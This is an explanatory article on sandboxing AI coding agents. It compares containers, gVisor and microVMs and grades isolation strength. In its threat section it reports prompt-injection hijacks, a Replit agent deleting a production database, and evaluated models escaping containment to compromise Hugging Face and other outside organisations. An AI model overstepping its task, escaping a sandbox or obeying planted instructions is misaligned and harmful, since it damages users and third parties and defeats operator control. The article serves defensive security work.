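# Sandboxing AI agents: what a minimum security bar for agent infrastructure should require

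## What is an agent sandbox, and whom does it protect?

An agent sandbox is an environment that limits what an AI agent can reach while it runs code. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, especially a shell, which is a text interface for giving a computer commands. Coding agents write programs, run them, read the errors and try again. Many companies sell coding agents as a hosted service. The customer types a request, and the code runs on the company's machines, often next to other customers' code. In *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, Luis Cardoso (2026) counted at least four kinds of separation called sandboxes. They differ a good deal in strength, so a buyer learns little from the word alone.

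### From a request to a running command

When a customer asks a hosted coding agent to fix a failing test, the request goes first to the harness, the ordinary program that runs the agent. The harness puts together a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the earlier conversation and the new request. It sends this list to the model, and the model returns text, which is all it can do by itself. Octopus Deploy, a maker of deployment software, compares the model to a string function that takes a prompt and returns a response.

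The text the model returns may include a tool call, a structured passage that names a tool and its input, such as the shell and the command that starts the test suite. The harness parses the passage and forwards the command to a machine, which executes it. A destructive command can do no harm until the harness forwards it. The harness then adds the output to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe this loop for agents that people run on their own computers, and hosted agents follow the same one. In the service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the harness calls the machine through a single function that takes a tool name and an input and returns a string.

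The kernel is the core of the operating system on the machine that receives the command. It controls memory, files, devices and processes. When a program needs to open a file or contact another computer, it makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. All containers on a machine share its kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines on one physical machine, called the host, and keeps them apart. A tenant is a customer whose code runs on the same machines as other customers' code. Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox.

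### Where the sandbox can stand

An operator can sandbox a single command or everything the agent does. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, covers this range. The smallest sandbox encloses only shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's file tools, hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments), and the helper servers that supply extra tools all run outside it. A larger sandbox encloses these as well, along with the rest of the agent process. The largest gives the session a virtual machine with a full operating system. Anthropic considers the smallest kind insufficient for fully unattended work because so much of the agent runs outside it.

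Hosted services must also choose where to put the harness. Anthropic first put everything (the harness, the session log and the generated code) in one container. If the container crashed, the session was lost. The security problem was worse, because the generated code ran beside the service's credentials, and a hijacked agent only had to read its own environment to find them. Anthropic then moved the harness out and made the container another tool for the harness to call. Sessions that did not immediately need a container also no longer had to wait for one, and the median delay before the first word of a response fell by roughly 60%. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* also separates the harness from "compute", and treats running the harness inside the sandbox as a convenience for prototypes. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a log of sandboxing news, calls the separated arrangement an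 external sandbox.

Developers should put the whole agent inside the sandbox, but hosting companies should move the harness out, because what surrounds the sandbox is different in each case. On a laptop, a harness outside the sandbox sits alongside the developer's private files and tools that can read them. In a hosted service, it sits on a separate server that runs none of the code the model writes. In both cases, generated code belongs inside the sandbox, and anything the operator must protect from that code belongs outside it.

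### Four threats, and who gets hurt

The simplest threat is an agent that makes a mistake. In *The Untrusted Tenant*, Zenla and Huang cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a code freeze in the summer of 2025. Nobody had attacked the agent. Such an error harms the user and anyone who depends on the user's data. Zenla is the chief technology officer of Edera, a sandbox vendor, and the essay argues for a separate kernel under every workload. But the Replit case gives that proposal little support, because the agent already had access to the database, and a separate kernel doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it has.

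An attacker can also take control of an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads. This is possible because, in the loop described above, the harness adds the text of a web page or a project's documentation to the same list of messages that holds the user's request. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. Engineers at the University of Cambridge write in their guidebook on sandboxes that there is no reliable way to guarantee an agent will never be steered like this. In March 2026 Willison reported a case, since fixed, in the Cortex agent of the data company Snowflake. A list of supposedly safe commands failed as a filter, and the hijacked agent ran an attacker's program. Here too the user suffers first, since the agent works with the user's files and credentials.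 The damage then spreads as far as those credentials reach. According to the Cambridge guidebook, a machine in an infrastructure team usually holds cloud credentials and keys that can affect production systems.

With a hostile tenant, the user is the attacker, and the model may be working perfectly. A customer opens an account and submits code aimed at the host, trying to reach the operator's systems or other customers' data. Less ambitious attackers waste the operator's money, for example by mining cryptocurrency. The sandbox has to protect the host operator and the other tenants from the person using it. Cardoso advises any operator who runs code from mutually distrustful parties on one kernel to assume that somebody will try to exploit flaws in that kernel. He offers this as prudence and gives no count of attempts, but cloud companies had long planned for untrusted tenants before agents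 came along.

A capable agent may also exceed its task without an attacker prompting it. In July 2026, according to Willison, the containment around an OpenAI cybersecurity test failed, and the model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a network that should have been closed was open and Claude compromised real organisations. The victims were third parties who had bought nothing from either company and had no say in how either built its test environments.

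It is debatable how far these cases apply to everyday coding agents. Both companies were testing offensive skills, and OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrails. Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that its environment was a simulation without internet access, so those incidents were closer to error than to defiance. The security engineer Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an open model from 2025 with a suitable harness could have done what OpenAI's model did, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. If he is right, operators can't treat this as a problem only for frontier laboratories.

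An operator watching the machine has a hard time telling these threats apart, because a program that reads a file and opens a connection makes much the same system calls whether the cause was a blunder, a planted instruction, a criminal customer or an overzealous model. This is the best argument for Zenla and Huang's proposed rule of treating every agent as an untrusted tenant. They reason that a model's output is untrusted data, so anyone who acts on it is executing untrusted code. Even under this rule, no single measure protects every potential victim. An operator who separates customers perfectly but leaves agents' internet access open has not protected outside organizations such as Hugging Face.

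### Boundary, policy and lifecycle

Cardoso breaks a sandbox into three decisions that people tend to blur together. The boundary is the line that the operator bets an attacker cannot cross, such as the one between a virtual machine and its host. (Which lines deserve that bet, and which are only speed bumps, is a question of its own.) The policy determines what code may touch on its side of the line: file paths, network destinations, devices, and how much memory and processor time. The lifecycle determines what persists from one run to the next. Each decision comes with a question for the operator:

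- What do this code and the host share?
- What can the code touch?
- What survives between runs?

Cardoso's answers for a coding agent that serves many tenants are fairly strict. The boundary is a microVM, a virtual machine that starts quickly and emulates few devices. The policy gives the agent access to the workspace but not to any host directories, allows outbound traffic only to an allowlist of destinations, and blocks direct access to devices. Each session runs in a new copy of a clean snapshot, and the operator destroys the copy when the session ends. A tool that only formats source code needs much less, so Cardoso would run it in a small language runtime with access to one directory, no network access, and a fresh start for every call.

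Suppose the microVM is flawless but the network is open. A company gives an agent access to its private source code and asks it to fix a bug. While working, the agent reads a web page with a planted instruction and sends the code to a stranger's server. The hypervisor has worked as intended and protected the host and other tenants, but it has not protected the company's code. Anthropic warns, for every option in its manual, that any sandbox that permits egress can leak whatever the agent can read. An allowlist reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the agent can still send data to any destination on the list, as Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* points out.

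Blocking the network doesn't make up for a weak boundary either. Cardoso lists "We'll just block the network" among the common mistakes, because hostile code on a shared kernel can attack that kernel without using the network. An operator has to get both the boundary and the network controls right, and getting one right doesn't show that the other works.

Lifecycle can fail while the other two look sound. In a passage that Willison quoted in October 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green describes how agents in separately isolated sandboxes changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache, a common store of downloaded software. Wiping everything after every run is the obvious remedy, but it would prevent work from pausing for human review and then resuming in the same workspace. OpenAI designed its sandboxes to allow this, and long tasks depend on it.

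The scheme is one practitioner's working model, with no standards body behind it, and it has at least one gap. Cardoso's questions cover what code can do once it is running, but not who may start it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face also ran code in sandboxes from Modal, a company that rents them out. According to a statement from Modal's chief technology officer, reproduced by Willison, a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet, and Modal's own isolation held.

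### Laptops and shared machines

On a developer's laptop, the person who runs the agent usually owns the files at risk and can decide how much protection to accept. The main worries are error and prompt injection. In Cardoso's account, the typical failure is an agent tricked into reading private keys or deleting a home directory, which doesn't require an undiscovered kernel flaw. Restrictions built into the operating system prevent much of this with little overhead. Anthropic varies the sandbox with the setting, as Willison summarised in May 2026. Claude Code on a user's own machine relies on these built-in restrictions. The Claude.ai website uses gVisor, a program that answers most system calls itself so that few reach the host kernel. The desktop product Cowork runs a full virtual machine, so the strongest separation is also used outside data centres.

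There is a case for worrying about agents on laptops first. Pirch and colleagues argue that user-run agents in the style of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, have the broadest and least governed attack surface of any publicly available agents. By May 2026, OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in about half a year. Such agents may well be the larger danger for an individual user, but that user can see the problem and switch on a sandbox immediately.

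A tenant on a hosted platform can't do the equivalent. Tenants don't choose their neighbours and can rarely inspect the host, and one successful attack on a shared kernel can expose everyone on the machine. All four threats are present at once, and much of the harm falls on people who never accepted the risk. The operator is the one party that can fix this, because it chooses the boundary for every customer. Shared infrastructure is therefore the main case for a minimum security bar, since a requirement can bind the operator and protect people who can't protect themselves.

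Octopus Deploy, by contrast, argues that the term "sandbox" has little meaning for shared agents, which are specialised agents that a company builds once and deploys for many users. It reasons that their tools are ordinary web services, which existing security practice already covers. This is correct for an agent whose only tool switches on a lamp, but not for an agent with a shell, which can do anything the machine permits. Octopus Deploy itself places environments for untrusted scripts at the extreme end of its scale, and hosted coding agents belong there too.

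## What separates an isolation boundary from a speed bump?

An isolation boundary is designed to withstand hostile code, and its makers treat any failure as a security flaw. A speed bump stops accidents or slows an attacker, but isn't designed to stop a determined one. The two look the same in ordinary use, because an agent that tries something forbidden gets an error message either way. The difference shows only when someone tries hard to get past them. An operator can still tell most of them apart in advance by using published documents to answer four questions about each measure.

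### Four tests

The most basic test is whether the confined code can switch the measure off or ignore it. Suppose an operator wants all web traffic to pass through a proxy, a program that relays traffic and can refuse some of it. The easy way is to put the proxy's address in an environment variable, a named setting that programs may read when they start. Programs that follow the setting use the proxy, but a program that doesn't read it connects directly. Code can't opt out of seccomp, the Linux kernel's filter for system calls, in this way. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filtered process passes its filter to any process it starts, and filters added later can only tighten the restrictions.

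It also matters whether a mechanism was designed to contain hostile code. Much of what makes up a container was not. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), a software developer's essay, describes namespaces, the kernel feature that gives each container its own view of processes, files and network, as a way to limit what a process can see, not as a security boundary. Cgroups cap memory and processor time to keep the system stable. The kernel's developers write that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describe seccomp, which does this filtering, as a tool for people who build sandboxes. gVisor, which handles most system calls itself, clearly meets the standard, since its *Security Model* gives defence of the system-call interface as the primary design goal.

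An isolation boundary also differs from a speed bump in how its maintainer treats a bypass. If the maintainer counts it as a vulnerability, users can expect a fix for the version they run and a public notice, usually with a CVE number (an identifier in the shared catalogue of security flaws). If the maintainer counts it as an ordinary bug, the fix may wait for the next release, and users of the old version aren't notified. This is the easiest test for an outsider to apply, because several maintainers publish their policies.

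The last test is how much code must be free of flaws for the isolation to hold. Security engineers call this the trusted computing base, which AI Engineer, a site for developers, defines as every piece of hardware, firmware and software that has to work correctly for the policy to be enforced. For anything that relies on a shared Linux kernel, that base includes the kernel, which *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* puts at about 40 million lines of code, with roughly 340 system calls leading into it. The virtual machine monitor, the program that sets up a microVM and emulates its devices, has tens of thousands of lines, according to *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, a vendor's statement of principles. Line counts are a crude guide, since an attacker can reach only part of the code and code quality varies, but these caveats are unlikely to account for a difference of about a thousand times.

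A measure that fails the first test is a speed bump, however well it does on the others, but passing that test is not enough to make it an isolation boundary. Most of the disagreement about sandboxes is over how much trusted code is acceptable, because there is no natural cut-off.

### What the maintainers promise to patch

Microsoft has the most explicit policy, the *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised on 20 May 2026. When somebody reports a vulnerability, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, it leaves the problem for a later version of Windows by default. It may make exceptions in either case.

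Microsoft's criteria define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. They list ten boundaries, including those between an ordinary program and the kernel, between one user and another, and between virtual machines. Anything not on the list doesn't count as a boundary. This is a good rule for buyers to copy, because whoever claims that a separation is secure then has to show that it is.

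Microsoft keeps a separate list of components that people commonly mistake for boundaries, and it added Windows Server containers in January 2019. These containers share the host's kernel, and Microsoft says they are not for "hostile multitenancy", meaning shared machines on which at least one tenant can't be trusted. For that it recommends Hyper-V isolated containers, which are the same containers, each wrapped in a lightweight virtual machine that runs on Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V. They fall under the virtual machine boundary, so Microsoft fixes escapes from them as security flaws.

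Microsoft's guidance on container security says the company will patch escapes from both types of container, but it doesn't treat every escape as a security issue. It classes an escape from a Windows Server container as a non-security bug if the process had administrator rights, while an escape by a process without those rights may count as a security issue. Microsoft therefore makes a stronger promise to a tenant whose code runs with few privileges than to one whose coding agent has administrator rights to install software, even if both use the same type of container.

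Microsoft distinguishes security boundaries from defence-in-depth features, which are speed bumps in the sense used here. Examples are address space layout randomization, which makes the position of code and data in memory hard to guess, and User Account Control, which asks for consent before a program changes the system. By default, Microsoft doesn't issue security updates for bypasses of these features. It reasons that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, since the attacker still needs a flaw in a real boundary or some other way in, such as tricking a user. Microsoft does pay researchers for reports about many of these features, so it evidently considers them worth having.

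Microsoft lists the line between programs and the kernel as a security boundary in its criteria, but its container guidance says the kernel is not a sufficient boundary for hostile tenants. These can both be true, because listing a boundary is a promise to patch it when it breaks, which tells operators little about how often it will break. A patch that arrives after an escape doesn't help a tenant whose data has already been taken. Operators should therefore treat the promise as necessary, but also look at the amount of trusted code before relying on the boundary.

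Linux has no single company to make such promises, and its developers wrote down a threat model only in May 2026. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, explained that automated bug-finding tools were producing more and more security reports, most of which should have been ordinary bug reports. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel documentation, states that the kernel guarantees that unprivileged users can keep their data from one another and can't alter the kernel or take privileges they don't have. A bug that breaks these guarantees is a security breach, but a failure in one of the kernel's extra self-protection measures is not a vulnerability on its own. The document leaves out what user namespaces make possible (they let an ordinary user hold administrator powers within a confined view of the system) and does not list containers among the kernel's guarantees.

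Container runtimes, the programs that set up containers, cover part of this gap. The maintainers of two widely used ones, runc and containerd, do treat escapes as vulnerabilities. AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026) covers five containerd flaws, each with its own CVE number, one of which let a malicious container image run commands on the host. But in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), its bulletin on three patched runc flaws, AWS said that it does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to separate its customers.

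gVisor's maintainers go further than Microsoft does for its shared-kernel containers. Under the policy in gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, an escape gets a CVE even if the attacker already had full administrator rights inside the sandbox; they call this the main scenario that gVisor exists to prevent. They do exclude attackers who control the sandbox's settings. The kernel's developers likewise exclude settings that knowingly weaken protection, and Microsoft excludes most of what an administrator can do. None of these promises helps an operator who has configured the system badly.

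### A scale from 0 to 4

The four tests examine one measure at a time, but a sandbox has many parts. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is an attempt to grade all of them. Its author complains in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* that "sandboxed" can mean anything from a microVM to a single read-only setting, and splits a sandbox into seven layers:

1. compute isolation, which separates the agent from the host
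2. resource limits on processor time, memory and disk
3. the filesystem boundary
4. the network boundary
5. the handling of credentials and secrets
6. action governance, or rules about which operations the agent may perform
7. observability and audit, the record of what the agent did

Each layer gets a grade for strength. A longer scoring guide, reposted by aliathiullah in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the levels:

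| Strength | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit at this layer |
| 1 | Cooperative | The confined code can ignore, avoid or reverse the limit |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program enforces the limit; the confined code can't get round it from inside, but the operator can change it from outside |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session, the operator included |
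| 4 | Structural | The processor's virtualization or encryption enforces the separation, or the thing to attack is simply absent from the sandbox |

A sandbox with no network device gets a 4 for its network layer because it has nothing to send traffic through. A credential that never enters the sandbox also gets a 4, because code running inside has no copy to steal.

The second grade, granularity, measures how finely the operator can set the control. It runs from 0 (no control) through 1 (on or off) and 2 (lists of what to allow or block) to 3 (rules that inspect the content of each request). A high score on one grade doesn't imply a high score on the other. A microVM, for example, scores 4 for strength and 1 for granularity.

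The author writes the results in a row as a fingerprint. E2B, a hosted sandbox service, gets 4.1 for compute isolation because it uses microVMs, but 1.1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets stored in environment variables. A single overall grade would hide that difference. When an operator combines products, the taxonomy takes the higher strength at each layer, not the sum, so two cooperative measures remain a 1. The guide also caps any layer whose enforcement depends on the compute boundary at the strength of that boundary, because code that breaks out of the sandbox also escapes the controls inside it.

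The taxonomy is at version 1.0 and awaits community review, and sandbox vendors could dispute many of its grades. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, praises the strength scale but points out that nearly all the product scores are based on documentation, not testing. It also puts namespaces at level 3, while the taxonomy puts them at level 2 unless they are combined with a filter such as seccomp. If careful readers can grade such a basic mechanism differently, each grade should come with its reasoning.

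### Five measures, graded twice

Sellers of agent sandboxes might offer any of these five measures. A command blocklist refuses shell commands that match known dangerous patterns. The proxy variable and the seccomp filter are described above. A hardened container has a seccomp filter, no administrator rights and as few other privileges as possible. A microVM gives the agent its own kernel.

| Measure | Can the code ignore it? | Built for hostile code? | Bypass patched as a vulnerability? | What must be free of flaws? | Strength |
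|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command blocklist | Yes | No | Depends on the vendor | No amount of correct code is enough | 1 |
| Proxy variable | Yes | No | No, since ignoring it is normal | Every program would have to comply | 1 |
| Seccomp filter | No | As one part of a sandbox | Unclear for the filter alone | The kernel code behind every permitted call | 3 |
| Hardened container | No | Microsoft and AWS say it isn't enough | Mostly | The shared kernel and the runtime | 3 |
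| MicroVM | No | Yes | Yes, in the case of Hyper-V | The hypervisor, the monitor and the processor | 4 |

The two methods agree on the weakest controls. A blocklist fails because an agent can nearly always get the same result with another command, so even a blocklist with no programming errors would leak. The list of safe commands in the Snowflake case failed in a similar way. The proxy environment variable fails because programs can ignore it without exploiting any flaw. An operator can raise its score to a 2 or 3 by forcing all traffic through the proxy from outside the program, though that can fail too. The TechRadar piece estimates the network control in OpenAI's July test at 2. The models in that test got out through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, which was their only permitted exit.

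They also agree at the top, but level 3 is a problem. A seccomp filter belongs there because the code can't remove it. But Docker's default filter blocks only 40 to 50 system calls, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, and around 300 still lead into the same kernel. An operator could block more if it knew which calls the workload needed. With a coding agent it doesn't, and gVisor's developers consider it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a reliable policy for arbitrary unknown programs. The filter is therefore firmly enforced but permissive by design, and the scale measures only how firmly a rule is enforced.

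The same blind spot gives both gVisor and the hardened container a 3 for compute isolation, though they differ considerably on the four tests. gVisor's developers built it for hostile code and treat escapes as vulnerabilities even when the attacker has full rights inside the sandbox. The Sentry, the part of gVisor that answers system calls, needs only about 70 of the host kernel's calls, so a flaw elsewhere in that kernel is mostly out of reach. A hardened container leaves the shared kernel directly exposed, and Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?* warns that a kernel vulnerability bypasses every control in a sandbox of this type.

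The scale and the four tests have a smaller difference at level 2. A control scores lower on the scale if the operator can reconfigure it during the session. The four tests don't count this against the control, since an agent inside the sandbox gains nothing from a switch that only the operator can reach. The lower score is reasonable if operators make mistakes under pressure, but that is a different risk from a hostile tenant.

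The guide isn't quite clear on how far to trust a 3 for compute isolation. Its threat table lists escape as "addressed" when compute isolation is at least 3 and resource limits are at least 2, but its checklist for buyers requires a 4 for untrusted code and gives generated code as an example. A hosting company should follow the checklist, because everything a coding agent writes and runs is generated code, and a hardened container would be enough under the threat table.

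### Is anything short of hardware a sandbox?

*The Sandboxing Manifesto* comes from NOFire, a company whose agents investigate failures in customers' production systems and hold credentials to those systems. The manifesto rejects grading altogether and defines a sandbox as an environment that lets the operator trust a specification instead of the agent. The operator specifies exactly what the environment contains, anyone can rebuild it from the specification and check that the result matches, and a hardware-isolated microVM enforces the specification in a way that no configuration can weaken.

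The Manifesto derives seven properties from this. The boundary is hardware virtualization. The workload starts with access to nothing and receives each permission explicitly. The trusted code is small enough to audit. The published specification matches what runs. Resource limits hold under attack, nothing undeclared survives the session, and settings can't weaken the isolation. The first property is the contentious one. The Manifesto states, "If the host kernel is in the trust path, it is not a sandbox," which excludes containers, seccomp filters and user-space kernels such as gVisor.

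*Let's discuss sandbox isolation* ranks isolation mechanisms along a spectrum from namespaces to microVMs, and argues that the common mistake is to treat isolation as binary. It places WebAssembly, which runs code with no system calls at all, outside the spectrum because it supports fewer programs. It argues that every boundary has flaws, that boundaries differ in how much effort it takes to find and exploit those flaws, and that operators should use as much isolation as the threat calls for.

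The hardware rule has a problem when taken literally. KVM, the hypervisor under many microVMs, is part of the Linux kernel, so the host kernel is in their trust path too. The Manifesto's defenders could fairly reply that the guest never makes system calls to the host and touches only a small part of its kernel, and that this is what the rule means. But that reply makes isolation a matter of degree, because gVisor also works by reducing how much of the host kernel the workload can touch. MicroVMs and gVisor then differ in how much of the kernel they expose and in hardware support, and calling gVisor "not a sandbox" needs more argument than the Manifesto gives.

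The Manifesto also cites a test that somewhat weakens its argument. In the test, run by the vendor Edera, a hypervisor-isolated product stopped 17 of 18 escape scenarios, and a misconfiguration caused the one failure. So settings can undo hardware isolation too, at least in that product.

But the strict view addresses a risk that the spectrum view tends to obscure. Operators weaken a boundary through a series of exceptions, each reasonable on its own, and get no signal when the total has become dangerous. If the agent starts with no permissions, a missing permission stops it and somebody has to make a decision, which leaves a record. Strict rules are also easier to check. A customer can verify that every tenant has a separate virtual machine, but it is much harder to verify that isolation is "proportionate to the threat", and neither side offers figures for what an escape costs an attacker.

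In practice, the two positions differ less than they seem to. For untrusted code from many tenants, the graded essay also says that the operator needs "a real boundary", and accepts only gVisor or a microVM. Both camps reject the shared-kernel container for this purpose, as do Microsoft and AWS. They still disagree about gVisor. It passes the tests on evasion, purpose and patching, and an attacker must break both the Sentry and the restrictions around it to reach the host. gVisor is an isolation boundary by the definition used here, though it may require trusting more software than the best microVMs do. The Manifesto's objection is better read as an argument for a stronger boundary.

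### What speed bumps are good for

Most agents on most days are careless rather than hostile, and a speed bump stops carelessness with little effort. The built-in restrictions on a developer's laptop are an example, and they can also make work faster. The same essay reports that when the code editor Cursor let its agent run freely within such limits and ask permission only to step outside them, there were roughly 40% fewer interruptions than when it asked about every command.

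Speed bumps also help behind a boundary. gVisor uses seccomp and namespaces as a second layer around the Sentry, so an attacker who compromises the Sentry must still get past them to reach the host. The seccomp filter is more useful there than around an arbitrary program, because gVisor's developers know which system calls the Sentry needs and can block the rest. A second layer is worth having because boundaries can also fail. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort on agent security into containment, and says that many of its most surprising failures happened there.

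A speed bump's benefit disappears if an operator gives up a stronger protection to get it. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* describes this mistake happening in production. A developer wants to hide processes from one another inside a container, finds that this requires an extra privilege, and gets it by running the whole container in "privileged" mode. The processes can no longer see each other, but the container has lost its system-call filter, its limits on administrator powers and its separation from the host's devices, so it is probably weaker than an ordinary container.

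## How do containers, user-space kernels and microVMs isolate an agent?

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests, and one test opens a settings file in the workspace. To open the file, the test makes a system call. Sandbox designs differ in which software handles that call and in how much of the machine an attacker gains by exploiting a flaw in that software.

That gain depends largely on the processor's mode. In user mode, a program can access only its own memory and must go through the kernel for everything else. In kernel mode, code can access all memory and every device. Processors that support virtualization add a guest mode, in which a virtual machine's kernel runs in kernel mode but can access only the memory that the hypervisor has given it.

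### Containers: one kernel does everything

In a container, the test program is an ordinary host process in user mode. When it makes the call, the processor switches to kernel mode and the host kernel takes over:

1. The seccomp filter checks the call's number and its numeric arguments. It can't check the file's path, because the program passes only the memory address of the path and the filter can't follow addresses. A filter can forbid opening files altogether, but it can't forbid opening one particular file.
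2. The kernel looks up the path in the container's mount namespace, its private view of the directory tree. Files outside that view have no path that the program could use.
3. The kernel compares the file's permissions with the program's user identity. An administrator could normally override them, but Linux divides the administrator's powers into separate capabilities, and container runtimes drop most of these at the start.
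4. If the operator has set Landlock rules, the kernel applies them next. Landlock limits a program and its child processes to listed directories, and a program can impose it on itself without administrator rights.
5. The filesystem code finds the file and returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for later reads. The container's control group, or cgroup, counts any memory this takes against the container's limit.

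All five steps run in the host kernel, which has full control of the machine, so strict rules don't help if an attacker finds a flaw in kernel code the container can reach.

Kernel bugs can also do damage without an attacker. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent's ordinary file search triggered a kernel bug and crashed the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines as an additional boundary, so a crash like this should take down one virtual machine and leave the physical host running.

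### Sandboxes around a single command

A container normally needs an image, a packaged set of files for the program to run in. Process-level tools need no image and restrict a command that is already on the host. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, puts namespaces around a command and can add a seccomp filter. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime confines a local agent with operating-system restrictions and uses a proxy to filter its network traffic by domain (Ghosh, 2026, *Tracekit Box*). With either tool, the settings file passes through the host kernel the same way it does in a container.

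*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) divides enforcement among three kernel features. Landlock enforces rules that the operator can fix in advance, such as which directories the agent may read. A seccomp filter blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. When a decision depends on what the program is doing at that moment, the kernel pauses the call and notifies a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox.

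Landlock alone can control whether the test may read its settings file. But if the operator wants to review the agent's changes before keeping them, the supervisor also handles requests to open files and redirects writes to a separate copy, which the operator can later accept or discard. This needs no administrator rights.

The supervisor has to guard against a program that changes its request after the check. For a network connection, it copies the destination address, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection itself, so a later change has no effect. It refuses any call it can't check safely.

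Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's tests, which covered forbidden files, forbidden network addresses and limits on memory and processes. The tests show that the rules work as written, but none of them attacks the kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and say that a microVM remains the right choice for hostile tenants. They also concede that cgroups hold up better than Sandlock's own limits against a program trying to exhaust the kernel's memory.

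### gVisor: a kernel that runs as a program

gVisor's Sentry answers the agent's system calls in place of the host kernel, but it is itself an ordinary host process in user mode. The call first has to reach it. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes two ways to divert it. One, called systrap, uses seccomp to intercept the call in the host kernel and redirect it. The other uses KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor, to switch between the program and the Sentry with the processor's virtualization features. It doesn't boot a guest kernel, so the Sentry still does the kernel's work in both cases.

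The Sentry looks up the settings file in its own directory tree and checks the permissions. If the file exists only in the sandbox's memory, the Sentry can open it itself. If the file is on the host's disk, the Sentry sends a request to the Gofer, a separate process that handles file access. The Gofer then makes its own request to the host kernel, which opens the file.

The host kernel's filesystem code therefore still runs, but a different program calls it, with arguments that the agent didn't write directly. An attacker trying to reach the host kernel would normally take over the Sentry first. That is harder than attacking an ordinary kernel of the same size because most of the Sentry is in Go, which prevents many memory errors. However, gVisor doesn't necessarily give each sandbox a private copy of files on the host's disk.

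The Sentry also uses its own code to handle network connections. When the agent opens a connection, the Sentry builds the packets and sends them through a virtual network device. The host kernel forwards the packets but doesn't handle the agent's connection requests.

These detours take time. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes moving nine agents at a healthcare technology company towards gVisor. Maiti estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and makes sequential file reads take 20 to 40% longer. He considers this acceptable because each call to the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. That is convincing for an agent that mostly waits for a model, but less so for one that compiles a large project and opens thousands of small files.

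gVisor also has to reimplement whatever a program expects from Linux, and it hasn't reimplemented everything. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that some system calls are missing, so gVisor runs fewer programs than Docker does. A coding agent may hit such a gap partway through a task, when it installs a tool that nobody tested in advance.

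### MicroVMs: the host receives requests for disk blocks

In a microVM, the test program's call goes to the guest kernel, a real Linux kernel that serves only this sandbox. The guest kernel looks up the path, checks the permissions and runs the filesystem code in guest mode. If the file's contents are already in the guest's memory, the host does nothing.

If they aren't, the guest kernel needs its disk, which is really a file on the host. In Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor that Amazon built for its serverless computing service, the read works like this:

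1. The guest kernel writes a request for certain disk blocks into its own memory and signals the virtual disk.
2. The signal causes an exit: the processor stops running the guest and switches to KVM, which runs in kernel mode on the host.
3. KVM alerts the Firecracker process, which runs in user mode on the host. Firecracker works out where the blocks are in the disk file and asks the host kernel to read them.
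4. Firecracker places the data in the guest's memory, and KVM notifies the guest kernel, which completes the original call.

The host never receives the file's path or the agent's system call, only a request for numbered blocks. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls one sandbox, and still needs a flaw in the virtual devices, the hypervisor or the processor to get any further. (Operators can restrict the monitor as well, which is part of hardening a hypervisor.)

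Ghosh's Tracekit Box is a complete example of an agent sandbox built this way. Its read-only system disk comes from an ordinary container image. A second disk holds a copy of the user's project, and a third collects the agent's edits to it. The virtual machine has no network card and communicates with the host only through vsock, a direct channel between the two. The harness sends commands over this channel to a small program in the guest, which runs them and returns the output. The host treats everything it receives from that program as untrusted, since a hostile agent could have taken over the program. When the job ends, Box turns the edits on the third disk into a patch, and the host decides whether to apply the changes to each file before updating the user's real project.

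DeepSeek's engineers wanted to give some guests access to a directory on the host, but Firecracker doesn't support the interface for that. Instead, they give each guest read-only disks for the shared software and a writable disk for its own data. This takes more work than sharing a directory, but omitting the interface leaves less code in Firecracker to attack.

### Kata Containers and Docker Sandboxes

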